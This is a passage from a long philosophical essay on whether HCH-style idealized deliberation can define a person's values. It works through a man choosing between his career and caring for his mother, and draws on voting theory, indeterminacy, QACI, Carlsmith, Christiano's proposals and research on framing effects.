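A majority vote needs no common scale, but it ignores strength of preference, and with three options it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose Hugh can keep the career (X), go part-time (Y) or give it up (Z). If runs are split equally among the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, with the best option first, then X beats Y in two thirds of runs, Y beats Z in two thirds, and Z beats X in two thirds. Whichever option Hugh picks, another option ranks above it in two thirds of runs.

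If Hugh compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, the order of comparison determines which option he chooses. Starting with X against Y leads to Z, starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with X against Z leads to Y. This cycle can occur only if part-time work comes last in some runs, perhaps because Hugh thinks that half-measures would fail both his mother and his employer. If part-time work never came last, every run that put X above Y would also put X above Z, so X could not beat Y and lose to Z.

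A unanimity rule avoids both problems by settling very few questions. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of runs grows. If each run independently has a 99% chance of returning "yes", a hundred runs will all return "yes" only about 37% of the time. When the runs disagree, the rule makes no choice and Hugh goes on working, so in effect it favours what he is already doing. Unanimity is more useful for ruling options out. Every run might reject leaving his mother without help, even if no two runs agree on who should provide it.

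In economics, satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want an AI to satisfice over the spread of their extrapolated wishes, giving civilisation "emergency first aid" without deciding its future. This suits cases in which one option is tolerable to everyone, but somebody has to set the threshold. Only part-time work qualifies for Hugh if the threshold is 6, and no option qualifies if it is 8. The scores must also share a common scale, so that a 6 means roughly the same thing in every run.

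Drawing one run at random requires neither a scale nor a threshold. Anyone who runs HCH once and follows the verdict is already doing this by default. But it exposes them to rare bad verdicts. If one run in a hundred recommends something terrible, a system that makes a thousand separate decisions this way will make about ten terrible ones on average. Repeated draws on the same matter can also reverse each other. For example, Hugh might resign on Monday and ask for his job back on Tuesday.

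### When nothing makes one verdict the right one

Averaging favors part-time work, the compromise, which has the highest average score. A random draw never selects it because no run ranks it first. Which method is more sensible depends on what the disagreement between runs means. Philosophers have studied a close parallel in choices that depend on a question with no definite answer.

Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, considers a man called Alpha who enters a machine, and a man called Omega who comes out. Alpha changes so much in the machine that it is indeterminate whether Omega is the same person. Alpha cares only about himself, and a broker offers him an investment that costs him a little now and brings Omega a great deal. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth +100 and refusing +10. If Omega is somebody else, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90.

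If a coin toss settled whether Alpha survived, he could calculate expected values of 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and he would invest. In the indeterminate case, "the same person" can be made precise in several acceptable ways, which Williams calls sharpenings, and no chance event settles whether Alpha survives. A proposition is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Its degree of truth is the share of sharpenings on which it is true, and these degrees add up as probabilities do. Williams nonetheless resists using them to calculate an average for Alpha to act on.

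Instead, he starts from a dominance principle that an act is impermissible if it does not maximise expected value on any sharpening. The rule he calls Caprice adds that every other act is permissible. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse, and if he faced the same offer many times, he could reasonably invest on some occasions and refuse on others. Isaac Levi, who developed a theory of indeterminate belief, preferred then choosing, roughly, the permissible act with the best worst outcome. Alpha would then refuse, since −90 is better than −100.

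If each set of scores is treated as a sharpening, Caprice permits Hugh to keep his career or give it up. It forbids part-time work, which isn't the best option in any run. Yudkowsky accepted the opposite result when he noted that a solution that satisfices the spread might not be the best decision of any individual. Most people in Hugh's position would probably also find part-time work a sensible compromise, especially as it scores 7 or 8 whichever way he reflects.

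The case for averaging is strongest when Hugh has a settled view and the runs differ because his copies sometimes misremember or misread. The average of many runs then comes closer to his view, provided that the errors aren't all in the same direction. The case for Caprice is stronger when the variance lies between specifications and nothing makes one wording the true one, because averaging would then treat a question without an answer as if it were a risk. Variance within a specification doesn't by itself favour averaging, since a man who is torn may also answer differently from day to day without a settled view for the average to approach.

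Caprice also needs a way to stop Hugh from reversing himself every week, and Williams discusses two. Hugh could remain uncertain but keep track of his past choices so that later ones don't conflict with them. Or he could make up his mind arbitrarily when he has to act, and treat the matter as settled from then on.

### Arguments that hold from every perspective

One can also look for the stable part of a person's views without counting runs or averaging scores. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) develops a method for analysts who want to give a client recommendations that the client would accept after considering all the relevant arguments.

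Their framework starts with a set of propositions on which the client wants to take a stand and a set of arguments that bear on them. A perspective includes everything that determines how the client would react to these arguments at a given moment, including his mood and the arguments he already has in mind. One argument trumps another in a perspective if the client, from that perspective, thinks it makes the other ineffective. An argument is decisive if no argument trumps it in any perspective. From these notions Cailloux and Meinard define two statuses that a proposition can have:

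- It is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- It is untenable if, for every argument in its favour, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective.

The client's deliberated judgment is the set of all justifiable propositions. Suppose the client expects rain because the forecast predicts it. He might accept the objection that forecasts are often wrong, and then the reply that they are right more often than wrong. A longer argument that includes this reply from the start may be decisive even though the shorter one wasn't. "It will rain" then belongs to his deliberated judgment, even if he would deny it before hearing the longer argument.

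For Hugh, the argument "I promised my father to look after her" supports giving up his career. The counterargument "I promised only to see that she was well cared for" trumps it on the quiet Sunday but not on the evening after his mother's fall. So the argument from the promise isn't decisive, but the counterargument doesn't trump it in every perspective either. If nothing else supports giving up his career, that proposition is neither justifiable nor untenable. Its status would be the same whether the counterargument trumped the argument from the promise in one perspective out of a hundred or in ninety-nine.

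The framework can also leave a client with incompatible conclusions. If two equally credible forecasts contradict each other and the client has no other evidence, both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" may be justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard regard this as a useful finding, since part of an analyst's job is to reveal when the arguments support incompatible options equally well.

They also prove a theorem about when every proposition is either justifiable or untenable. It requires four conditions:

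- If one argument trumps another in some perspectives but not in others, then some further argument trumps the trumping argument in at least one perspective.
- If a decisive argument always defeats an objection, the original argument has a replacement that is no longer open to that objection and is open to no new ones.
- No argument has infinitely many counterarguments.
- No chain of counterarguments goes on forever or runs in a circle.

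Under these conditions, an analyst can also identify the deliberated judgment by questioning the client, without putting him into every possible perspective. She needs a reply he accepts to each objection to the arguments she relies on, and a counterargument he accepts to each argument for a proposition she rejects. Although each proposition is either justifiable or untenable, "yes" and "no" can both be justifiable, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a single verdict.

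Hugh may not meet the conditions anyway. If fear alone changes his reading of the promise, with no argument that defeats the milder reading, he violates the requirement that changes of mind be supported by an argument. The demand for agreement across every perspective is also severe, because one perspective in which Hugh is drunk or has misread a message can stop an argument from being decisive. Somebody therefore has to decide which perspectives to admit, though not how much weight to give each.

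### How QACI weights its answers

QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") is a proposal from the research group Orthogonal that weights many possible answers. Leake and Persson set out its mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. A person receives a question in a computer file and later saves an answer on the computer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good scoring of the AI's possible actions.

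To give this a mathematical meaning, the definition has to locate the file among all the universes that a program could compute. It uses pairs of programs, one that extracts the file from a state of the world and one that replaces it with a different file. A pair gets more weight if its programs are simple and quick to run and if the altered world shares much of its past with the real one. Further programs then locate the answer in the future of the altered world. The weight of an answer is the sum of the weights of all the ways of locating it.

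QACI next treats each answer as a piece of mathematics that should define a scoring function, which gives every available action a number from 0 to 1. It discards answers that don't define one. For each way of locating the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the remaining functions to sum to 1, so that a question with hard-to-find answers doesn't count for less. They then suggest combining all the functions into one with either a weighted average or a bargaining rule. They consider the bargaining rule because it might reduce the power of some scoring functions to threaten others.

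QACI has a distribution of answers, but its weights partly measure how easily a program can find each answer, not just how often the person would give it. The provisional model of physics also gives less weight to later states of the world, so an answer that takes the person longer to write loses weight, other things being equal, which is odd for a procedure meant to capture careful thought.

The distribution also reflects errors in locating the answer. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a method that extracts the file correctly in one world returns "garbage" in the vast majority of others. The hope is that the correct extractions will outweigh this noise. An answer's low weight may therefore mean that the person would rarely give it, or only that the extraction methods rarely find it.

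Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem of scales either. Suppose two answers have equal weight. The first author sees little difference between the actions and gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, while the second gives A 0 and B 1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins because the second author used the whole range. That is the right result if he cares ten times as much about the choice, but not if he just tends to give more extreme scores.

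### Who chooses the weights?

The obvious objection to the distribution view is that somebody must choose how much weight each wording gets. Hugh's pooled figure was 50% only because each wording got half the runs. If the wording about his mother's need gets three quarters of them, the figure rises to 70% and most runs favour giving up his career, even though nothing about Hugh has changed.

The result of weighting wordings equally depends on what counts as a separate wording. If somebody adds three paraphrases of the question about giving up his career, each of which also gives "yes" 10% of the time, there are five equally weighted wordings and the pooled figure falls from 50% to 26%. A preference for simplicity, like QACI's, avoids counting paraphrases separately, but it depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and the shortest wording of a question need not be the fairest.

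The best reply is that weights often don't matter. A pooled figure is an average, so it lies between the lowest and highest figures for individual wordings. If every reasonable wording gives "yes" in 83% to 91% of runs, no choice of weights can bring the pooled figure below 83%. Anyone reporting a distribution should therefore give this range alongside the pooled figure. For Hugh's two wordings, the range is 10% to 90%, so the weights would decide the result. People would still have to agree on which wordings are reasonable, but that is easier than agreeing on an exact weight for each.

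Where the weights do matter, rules can limit how far anyone steers the result. Yudkowsky faced a similar problem with the starting rules of his proposal. He thought programmers might try more than one plausible definition of what humanity wants, but that searching through many for a result they liked would be gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). By the same measure, a person who may choose among sixteen wordings after seeing their verdicts has 4 bits of influence, more than enough to settle a yes-or-no question if the wordings disagree. Fixing the wordings and weights in advance removes this influence, though it doesn't show that the weights are correct.

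Hugh could also choose the weights by asking HCH, but he would have to word that question too, and different wordings might favour different weights. Yudkowsky accepted that such a process has to start from something the programmers supply. It can then improve its own rules step by step until they stop changing, but different starting points may lead to different stable rules. He was content with that if all of those stable rules led to a good future. People who disagree about the best voting rule can, after all, still agree to reject one that would make everybody worse off.

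A distribution of answers works well for someone who wants to avoid disaster, but less well for someone who wants HCH to define what Hugh values, since choosing a procedure may itself be a value judgement. If reasonable wordings give results ranging from 10% to 90%, there is no special reason to think that any one set of weights represents him. Hugh can still learn from the distribution that his mother must have daily help, provided that every wording agrees on it, but he would still have to decide whether to give that help himself.

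## The view that indeterminacy defeats HCH as a definition of values

Hugh can get a single figure for his career question by stipulating the weights on his wordings. The figure then depends partly on what he stipulated, and it is doubtful that a stipulation can make a verdict one of his values. The argument against HCH as a definition of values is as follows.

1. If HCH defines Hugh's values, an option is good by his lights because HCH would endorse it.
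2. On some questions, reasonable specifications of HCH return opposite verdicts.
3. Neither the world nor Hugh's own attitudes single out one specification as correct.
4. On those questions, whoever picks the specification picks the verdict.
5. A verdict that depends on an arbitrary pick does not thereby become one of Hugh's values.

Whether and how often reasonable specifications clash is an empirical question, but the claim that nothing singles out a correct one is philosophical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued for that claim in detail. He writes about idealization in general, not HCH, so applying his argument to Hugh's tree extends it.

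An idealization procedure is any process, real or imagined, that turns someone's present attitudes into the attitudes they would hold under better conditions. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would favour it after such a procedure. The word "because" is needed since someone who thinks that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes could also hold that ideal reflection would discover it. On the view Carlsmith examines, the procedure produces the value rather than discovering it.

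The view appeals to people because it allows that they can be wrong about their own values, but doesn't posit values "out there". Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. By his own standards, the man is making a mistake. Hugh would make a similar mistake if he kept his career because he believed his mother was coping, when she was hiding her falls from him.

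Carlsmith then describes a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a fixed slot in its design. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the slot still held the same words. But they could find out what it values by reading the slot, without any idealization. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires. The output of the idealization procedure therefore defines Hugh's values, so nobody can require the procedure to leave them unchanged or test it for accuracy. Some restriction on the procedure is still necessary, because enough brainwashing could make Hugh want to eat bricks. Carlsmith looks for a justification for that restriction outside the person's attitudes, in their present attitudes, and in their idealized ones.

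### Choosing a procedure without consulting Hugh

Full information is the most promising candidate for a neutral procedure. It would correct the man with the robot puppy. A fully informed person would also have nothing left to learn from the world, so any remaining decision would be theirs alone. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view but raises several difficulties.

One problem is how strange the informed person would be. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. A world of happy puppies seems safer, but this enlarged Carlsmith warns that choosing it would be a dreadful mistake. He may be a wiser Carlsmith or a stranger who began as Carlsmith. We wouldn't treat what an ant would want if it knew everything as what the ant truly values.

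The order of experiences may also matter. Someone who reads a certain novel before having a certain experience might end up with different values from someone who has the experience first. This path dependence remains even if both people know everything at the end.

More information may also fail to resolve conflicts between a person's ends. If Hugh can't work out from what he knows now how to weigh his mother's comfort against work he loves, it is unclear why knowing everything would help. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. But the person must still decide how far to override intuitions for the sake of simpler principles. Physicists making a similar trade-off can choose the balance that has predicted best, but if values have no independent truth, Hugh has no record of successful predictions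 to guide him.

Carlsmith extends this worry to a proposal that resembles HCH, in which many copies of a person argue, trade and vote. Somebody has to design the institutions in which they do this, and "the best institutions" probably has no meaning without values to judge them by.

HCH has a weaker claim to neutrality than full information does. Its copies get more thinking time but few new facts, since they all begin with Hugh's memories. Its settings also need a defence, including the choice to start the copies on the quiet Sunday or on the evening after the fall. Carlsmith's question of why idealizers prefer a cool hour to a hot one applies here too. That evening Hugh is frightened, but he also sees his mother's need more vividly than on Sunday. Anyone who calls the fear a distortion and the vividness an insight has already made a judgement about how he should live.

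*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's 2012 definition, which left a simulated person to reflect for centuries, merely replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but hardly anyone has a useful intuition about how long that should be. Similarly, few people could say why nine levels of copies in HCH would express Hugh's values better than ten.

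### Letting his present attitudes decide

Hugh could reply that he wants the Sunday state, the plain wording and an hour per copy, because that is how he makes the decisions he trusts. This reply fits a view that grounds value in the person, but Carlsmith finds three problems with it.

Hugh may disagree with himself about procedures as much as about his mother. A group that can't agree on a voting rule can't solve the problem by resolving to vote under the best one. Carlsmith doubts that each person is already running a definite program for working out their values and only needs time to finish it, as defenders sometimes assume. The procedure that someone would set up might depend on the weather, on breakfast, or on which books they had read. The answer to which of those situations best represents their real plan might depend on the same things.

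It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should govern all the others. Carlsmith describes a woman who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people side with the wish, but it is also a desire, and the fact that it is about another desire doesn't explain its authority. Hugh's preference for calm reflection is one attitude among many. If calm reflection leads him to conclude that he should stop visiting his mother, his love for her might be a reason to distrust the reflection.

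The last problem is that Hugh could never choose the wrong procedure. If his approval of the one-hour limit makes it correct, his horror at the resulting verdict has no bearing on whether it was correct. Yet people do revise a method when following it would mean giving up something they cherish. They also think others choose badly, for example when someone prefers a procedure that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much.

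### Letting his idealized attitudes decide

We could allow for such mistakes by defining the right procedure as the one Hugh would choose if he were idealized. But this definition is circular, because it requires a procedure for idealizing him.

A procedure can resolve the circularity by ratifying itself, meaning that Hugh would choose it after undergoing it. Carlsmith objects that this test is far too easy to pass. A brainwasher who makes Hugh love paperclips can also leave him grateful for the brainwashing, because it led him to care about them. Very different procedures could pass the test and produce very different values.

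Carlsmith also describes a regress. Any step of a procedure could be a mistake, so it seems better to add a check, but the steps of the check could also be mistaken. He imagines a definition on which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years' thought. One could just as well ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking, as in a contest to name the largest number. His complaint is that the procedure has to define the truth about value, yet each candidate looks worse than a slightly longer one. He is not objecting that such processes are impractical or fail to give certainty.

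HCH is especially vulnerable to this regress because copies, hours and levels are explicit numbers. A finite budget gives Hugh's equation a single solution, but any particular budget raises the question of why it isn't larger. Letting the numbers grow and accepting the verdict once it stops changing doesn't always solve the problem. It fails for the contrary Hugh, whose verdict alternates forever, and it can also fail for a more sensible man if more than one number grows.

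For example, longer thought might strengthen Hugh's attachment to his promise, while extra levels of checking weaken it. Suppose each copy has t hours, there are d levels, and the verdict is "yes" when t is greater than d and "no" otherwise. The verdict then settles on "no" if d grows while t stays fixed, and on "yes" if t grows while d stays fixed. More time and more checking both look like improvements, but "the verdict with unlimited time and checking" has no meaning until somebody decides how fast each grows.

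### Asking HCH to choose its own settings

HCH seems able to resolve this indeterminacy itself, since it can take any question. Hugh could ask it which wording, time limit and depth to use for the career question. Let S be a finite list of candidate specifications, and let f(s) be the member of S that HCH recommends when run under s. A specification s ratifies itself if f(s) = s.

If the Sunday and evening specifications are the only candidates, both might pass. Hugh might trust his calm on Sunday and his alarm on the evening after the fall. Each specification would then recommend itself, and their opposite verdicts would both stand. It is also possible that neither passes. On Sunday Hugh might think that he should decide about his mother while her need is vivid to him, and on the evening he might wish to wait until he is calmer. Each specification would then recommend the other, and repeated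 questioning would alternate between them forever.

Chance appears to help by giving Hugh a set of weights that come from his own deliberation. Suppose a run on the Sunday specification recommends keeping it nine times in ten and switching to the evening specification otherwise, while a run on the evening specification recommends keeping it eight times in ten and switching to Sunday otherwise. If each recommendation governs the next run, then over many runs the process will use the Sunday specification two thirds of the time, whichever specification it started with. The weights are therefore 2/3 for Sunday and 1/3 for the evening, at which moves away from Sunday balance moves back (2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3 × 0.2).

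The weights measure how consistently each specification recommends itself, which isn't the same as wisdom. A third specification could have every copy first read a tract that persuades him to recommend reading the tract. If the other two specifications recommend this one only once in a thousand runs, the process reaches it after a thousand runs on average and never leaves, so in the long run it gets all the weight. Somebody could keep it off the list of specifications, but then whoever wrote the list would be making the choice.

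The exercise can still rule out some specifications. If the Sunday and evening trees both reject a fifteen-minute limit as too short, Hugh has a good reason to drop it. But several specifications may remain, and an HCH run that favors one of them shows that it is the right one only if we assume that the run itself had the right settings.

### Whether present attitudes determine an outcome

A defender might still hope that Hugh's present attitudes contain one answer, even if no procedure is guaranteed to find it. Several writers doubt this, for different reasons.

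Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about AI alignment, points out that human thinking tends to diverge on subjects such as politics and religion, where people can't easily check their ideas with an experiment or a proof. He also suspects that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views badly under-determined, and that their surroundings, especially the status games they play, supply much of the rest. Some of those games reward people for refusing to reconsider their views. Hugh's sense of what he owes his mother may partly reflect what his colleagues or his sister would think of him, and each copy of him in the tree inherits that concern.

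June Ku, who designed a rival definition of human values, replied to Dai that a definition can follow a person's correct reasoning and leave out the biases. She thought status was a bigger problem for Christiano's 2012 proposal, which simulates the whole person, as HCH does. Ku's definition needs a theory of which reasoning is correct, and Dai worried that it rested on strong assumptions about the nature of ethics.

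Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has long argued that human preferences are under-defined, contradictory and easy to manipulate. Part of his argument is that we can't infer what a man wants from his behaviour without assumptions about how he reasons, because the same choices fit a man who wants something and plans well, and a man who wants the opposite and plans in a way that defeats his own aim. HCH doesn't have to infer preferences, because it runs copies of the person. But when two trees disagree, we need to know which one contains the error, and a perfect record of what the copies did won't settle that by itself.

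*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, and that a utility function neglects this possibility. If Hugh's loyalty to his mother and his devotion to engineering are incommensurable, there is no exact rate of exchange between them for a larger tree to find. The copy at the root must still return an answer, and if his instructions allow only "yes" or "no", that format will force a ranking that his values don't contain.

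Lukas Gloor, who writes about the foundations of ethics, criticises a wager that people sometimes make in favour of reflection. If all good procedures lead to the same place, the wager goes, a person who clings to their present convictions misses something important. If they don't, every outcome is on the same footing, so deferring costs nothing. Let c be the probability that the procedures converge, g the gain from deferring if they do, and l the loss from deferring if they don't. Deferring pays on average when

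c × g > (1 − c) × l.

The wager sets l to zero, so any chance of convergence is enough. Gloor thinks this suits only people whose values are still under-defined. Someone with firm convictions could give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a rather arbitrary result. Hugh needs c to be above 0.5 if he would lose as much as he might gain, and above 0.8 if he would lose four times as much.

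Gloor compares the two on one scale because both involve feeling drawn to certain principles or ways of living. He thinks convergence appeals to people because they would feel this way after their best reflection, and a person with firm convictions already does. He recommends cautious reflection that fills gaps without endangering such convictions. Hugh, for example, might rule out leaving his mother without help and let HCH work on everything else. Carlsmith agreed that this was reasonable, and added that people who are very unsure of their values might also prefer a cautious procedure.

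Dai's conclusion is less sceptical than Gloor's. He suggests that the appeal to idealized selves may be a placeholder until people understand what morality is. "Believe whatever your ideal self would believe" might once have served as a stopgap philosophy of mathematics, but few people would find it attractive now. If ethics turns out to be similar, clashes between Hugh's trees would show that HCH is unreliable, but his question could still have an answer.

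### Vagueness and authority

The defender's simplest reply is that a vague concept can still have clear cases, as "evening" clearly includes nine o'clock at night. HCH would then define Hugh's values wherever the reasonable specifications agree, and the career question may be a borderline case. Carlsmith grants that wide disagreement between idealized selves may be tolerable.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a definition must settle everything. It still leaves HCH without a verdict on the career question, and it leaves open how many of Hugh's important questions are like that one. It also doesn't explain why HCH's verdict should bind him where the specifications agree. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure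 led to it. What a person would become under certain conditions is a fact about them, and they still have to decide how to respond to it.

A defender could also accept that the choice of specification is arbitrary and deny that this matters. The voting age is arbitrary too, and adults' votes still count. But a legislature has the standing to set the voting age, and only Hugh has comparable standing over his own values. He can adopt the Sunday specification as he might make a resolution, which gives him a reason to follow its verdicts. Their authority then comes from his decision, and HCH is a tool he can stop using. This is close to Carlsmith's conclusion that people must partly create their values by choosing.

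Christiano's position is closer to this view than his phrase "enlightened judgment" suggests. In reply to Carlsmith, he called the judgement of an idealized self a useful heuristic about goodness but agreed that it doesn't really work as a definition. He proposed small steps, each of which endorses the next. People in danger or in conflict with one another can first remove the danger, then decide from a better position how to reflect. He expected this approach to lose its value after a few steps, once people had dealt with the most obvious problems and faced hard questions about which idealization is best. He added that even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person isn't a single coherent thing and different procedures could shift the balance between their conflicting desires.

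### Christiano's 2021 definition

A later proposal of Christiano's builds the small steps into a definition. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to train an AI system to reveal what it knows. It mostly concerns "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have unambiguous answers, such as whether a person seen on camera is really unharmed. An appendix sketches how honest answers to such questions could define a goal for a powerful system, with a warning that the sketch is not fully precise and may not be desirable.

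Christiano explained that the 2012 definition had asked an AI system to reason about an enormous abstract computation. It also relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who might reach bad conclusions or at least different ones. The 2021 definition relies on people whom the AI might actually bring about and protect. It works as follows:

- The AI considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a possible future.
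- Hugh compares the people who might exist in those futures a day from now, by asking the AI simple questions about what has happened to them. He picks the one whose decisions he would trust most, usually a slightly older version of himself.
- The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick in turn, and whom the next delegate would pick, and continues for a long time.
- The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

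Each choice in the chain is local. If one possible Hugh had dinner tonight and another went hungry, today's Hugh will probably trust the one who ate. He never has to judge the distant future, because later delegates will have had time to learn about it.

The AI also doesn't need to predict in detail what the last delegate will want in order to act on the definition. It can keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf and wait for them to make up their minds. Delegates who disagree about almost everything would still object if the AI had let them starve or lose control of their future. The same action today can therefore be right under a wide range of possible values.

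Many of the choices that caused problems for HCH reappear in a new form. Somebody must set the length of the chain and of each step, for which the sketch suggests 24 hours. They must also decide which people Hugh may choose among, which depends on the worlds the AI considers. Because the real world isn't deterministic, Hugh picks a probability distribution over delegates, and the definition needs a rule for combining their preferences at the next step. The report describes the problem as far from straightforward but probably soluble.

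Small errors can accumulate along the chain. A century contains about 36,500 daily steps. If each step had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of sending the chain badly astray, the chance of getting through the century without this happening would be only about 2.6%. If the risk per step were one in a million, that chance would be about 96%. The report accepts the danger but notes that ordinary life has it too, since people's choices each day affect who they will be when they choose the next day.

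Hugh could also drift without making any error he would recognise. Tomorrow, a version of him who spent the day with his mother and a version who spent it at work would both be acceptable delegates. Both ate, slept and met nobody dishonest. After a year of such days, one chain of delegates may end with a devoted carer and the other with a contented engineer, and the two may disagree about the promise even though every delegate passed the daily checks.

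The report offers a partial remedy, originally developed to deal with subtle manipulation. In its example, a ten-second advertisement is so well crafted that the viewer devotes himself to paperclips five years later. Beforehand, he would have been indifferent between seeing this advertisement and many others, and after nearly any of the others he would have thought that devoting himself to paperclips was a bad idea. So the definition should by default favour what he would conclude on average across worlds that look equally good to him beforehand.

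The average can also mislead. If most of the gas mixtures that people might breathe slowly deranged them, sane reflection would be the unusual result. The report therefore allows an exception for the conditions most like those humans are adapted to. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which worlds to include in the average and which similarities to the past count. For Hugh, a year of caring for a parent and a year in a drawing office may both qualify.

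Dai asked how the AI would find out what the last delegate thinks about today's choice, since that person will be busy with their own life. Copying them into a virtual room to ask would mean relying on hypothetical people again. Christiano hoped to ask each person only about their own future. He conceded that people might hide a regret about the past if admitting it would lead the AI to choose a history in which they never existed, and he didn't see a clear way to handle this.

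### Three jobs for HCH

HCH could constitute Hugh's values, estimate them, or advise him about them. These jobs tolerate very different amounts of disagreement between specifications.

To define Hugh's values, HCH must give a verdict wherever he has a value, and there must be a reason why that verdict has authority over him. When specifications of HCH disagree, the disagreement can't count as error, because there is no independent fact about his values for them to get wrong. A defender can restrict the definition to points on which every reasonable specification agrees, but must then accept that Hugh has no settled values elsewhere. The restriction matters most when a powerful system pursues the values HCH defines. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that pursuing a close approximation to the right goal as hard as possible can lead somewhere very different from pursuing the goal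 itself. Two specifications that differ slightly about Hugh's duties might therefore lead such a system to aim for very different worlds.

HCH's verdicts don't need to agree as much to estimate Hugh's values as they do to define them. If Hugh has values that don't depend on HCH, he can use even opposite verdicts as evidence about them, provided he knows roughly how the verdicts err. A procedure that is right 60% of the time can still be useful. If its errors were independent, the majority of 101 runs would be right about 98% of the time. Real trees would do worse because copies of Hugh share his blind spots. Nobody has a more accurate measure of his values to find out how much worse, but a tree's poor performance on questions with known answers would give him some warning.

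HCH needs the least determinacy when it is used as an adviser. It is worth consulting if Hugh decides better with it than without it, and two trees that disagree may help him more than one if he can read their reasons. Carlsmith uses imagined versions of himself in this way. He trusts a patient, well-travelled ghost of himself a good deal, and trusts its successors less as they become harder to understand. Hugh could read the Sunday tree's case for keeping his career and the evening tree's case for giving it up, notice that they disagree over what he promised his father, and make up his mind about the promise.

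An AI system that treats HCH's verdict as its goal removes this last stage. If nobody can overrule the verdict, it has the same practical effect as a definition, even if the system's designers think of HCH as an estimate or as advice. Whoever chose the wording and the depth has then made part of Hugh's decision for him.

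## Does the wording of a question still matter after long deliberation?

The person who words a question can influence Hugh's verdict only if the wording still matters after the copies have deliberated. A defender of HCH can expect the copies in a large tree to notice a slanted question and correct for it. If Hugh read "Should I give up my career to care for my mother?" in a hurry, he might think mainly about his career. With thousands of copies, one will have time to point out that the question mentions the loss of his career first, and the copies above it can allow for that.

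A critic can reply that every copy thinks like Hugh, so if a phrase sways him at the root, similar phrases will sway the copies below. He also writes their questions while under the phrase's influence. A larger tree might then return a better-argued version of his first impression.

Nobody can test this on a tree of Hughs. But psychologists have measured how much wording sways people who think alone, and other researchers have measured how much it sways language models, which can serve as the nodes in trees that people actually run.

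### When two wordings ask the same question

A change of verdict counts as framing sensitivity only if both wordings express the same question. "What do I value?" and "What should be done?" are different questions. Hugh could value his work above everything else and still think he should look after his mother. If HCH gives different verdicts on these questions, both may be correct. The person who consults HCH has to decide which answer he wants.

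The best-known example of rewording a question without changing its content comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants were asked how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and that the gamble gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The outcomes are identical, but 72% of the first group chose the certain programme and only 22% of the second did, according to *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021).

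Some psychologists doubt that even these wordings are equivalent. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". People who read them this way could reasonably prefer the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

A change of grammatical person is harder to classify. In an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought that "Jim" was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the traveller was "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% for "Jim" and 36% for "you". Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that this may not be a framing effect, because readers know much more about their own motives and abilities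 than about Jim's. That explanation doesn't apply to Hugh's copies, who know just as much about "Hugh" as about "me". If "Should Hugh care for his mother?" and "Should I care for my mother?" gave different verdicts, the wording would be responsible.

The same test applies to "now that she needs me". A stranger could learn something from the phrase, but Hugh already knows that his mother needs help, so for him it only makes the fact more prominent. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models tends to miss this distinction, confusing framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. Its experiments hold the facts fixed.

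### Philosophers who were asked to reflect

Professional philosophers have long practice in moral argument, often about the same cases that psychologists use. If deliberation removes the effects of wording and order, philosophers should be less affected than other people.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with two other groups and found that the order in which cases were presented affected judgments by a similar amount in all three. The cases included the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person (Switch) or pushes one person into its path (Push). The order also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of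 saving others than as a side effect.

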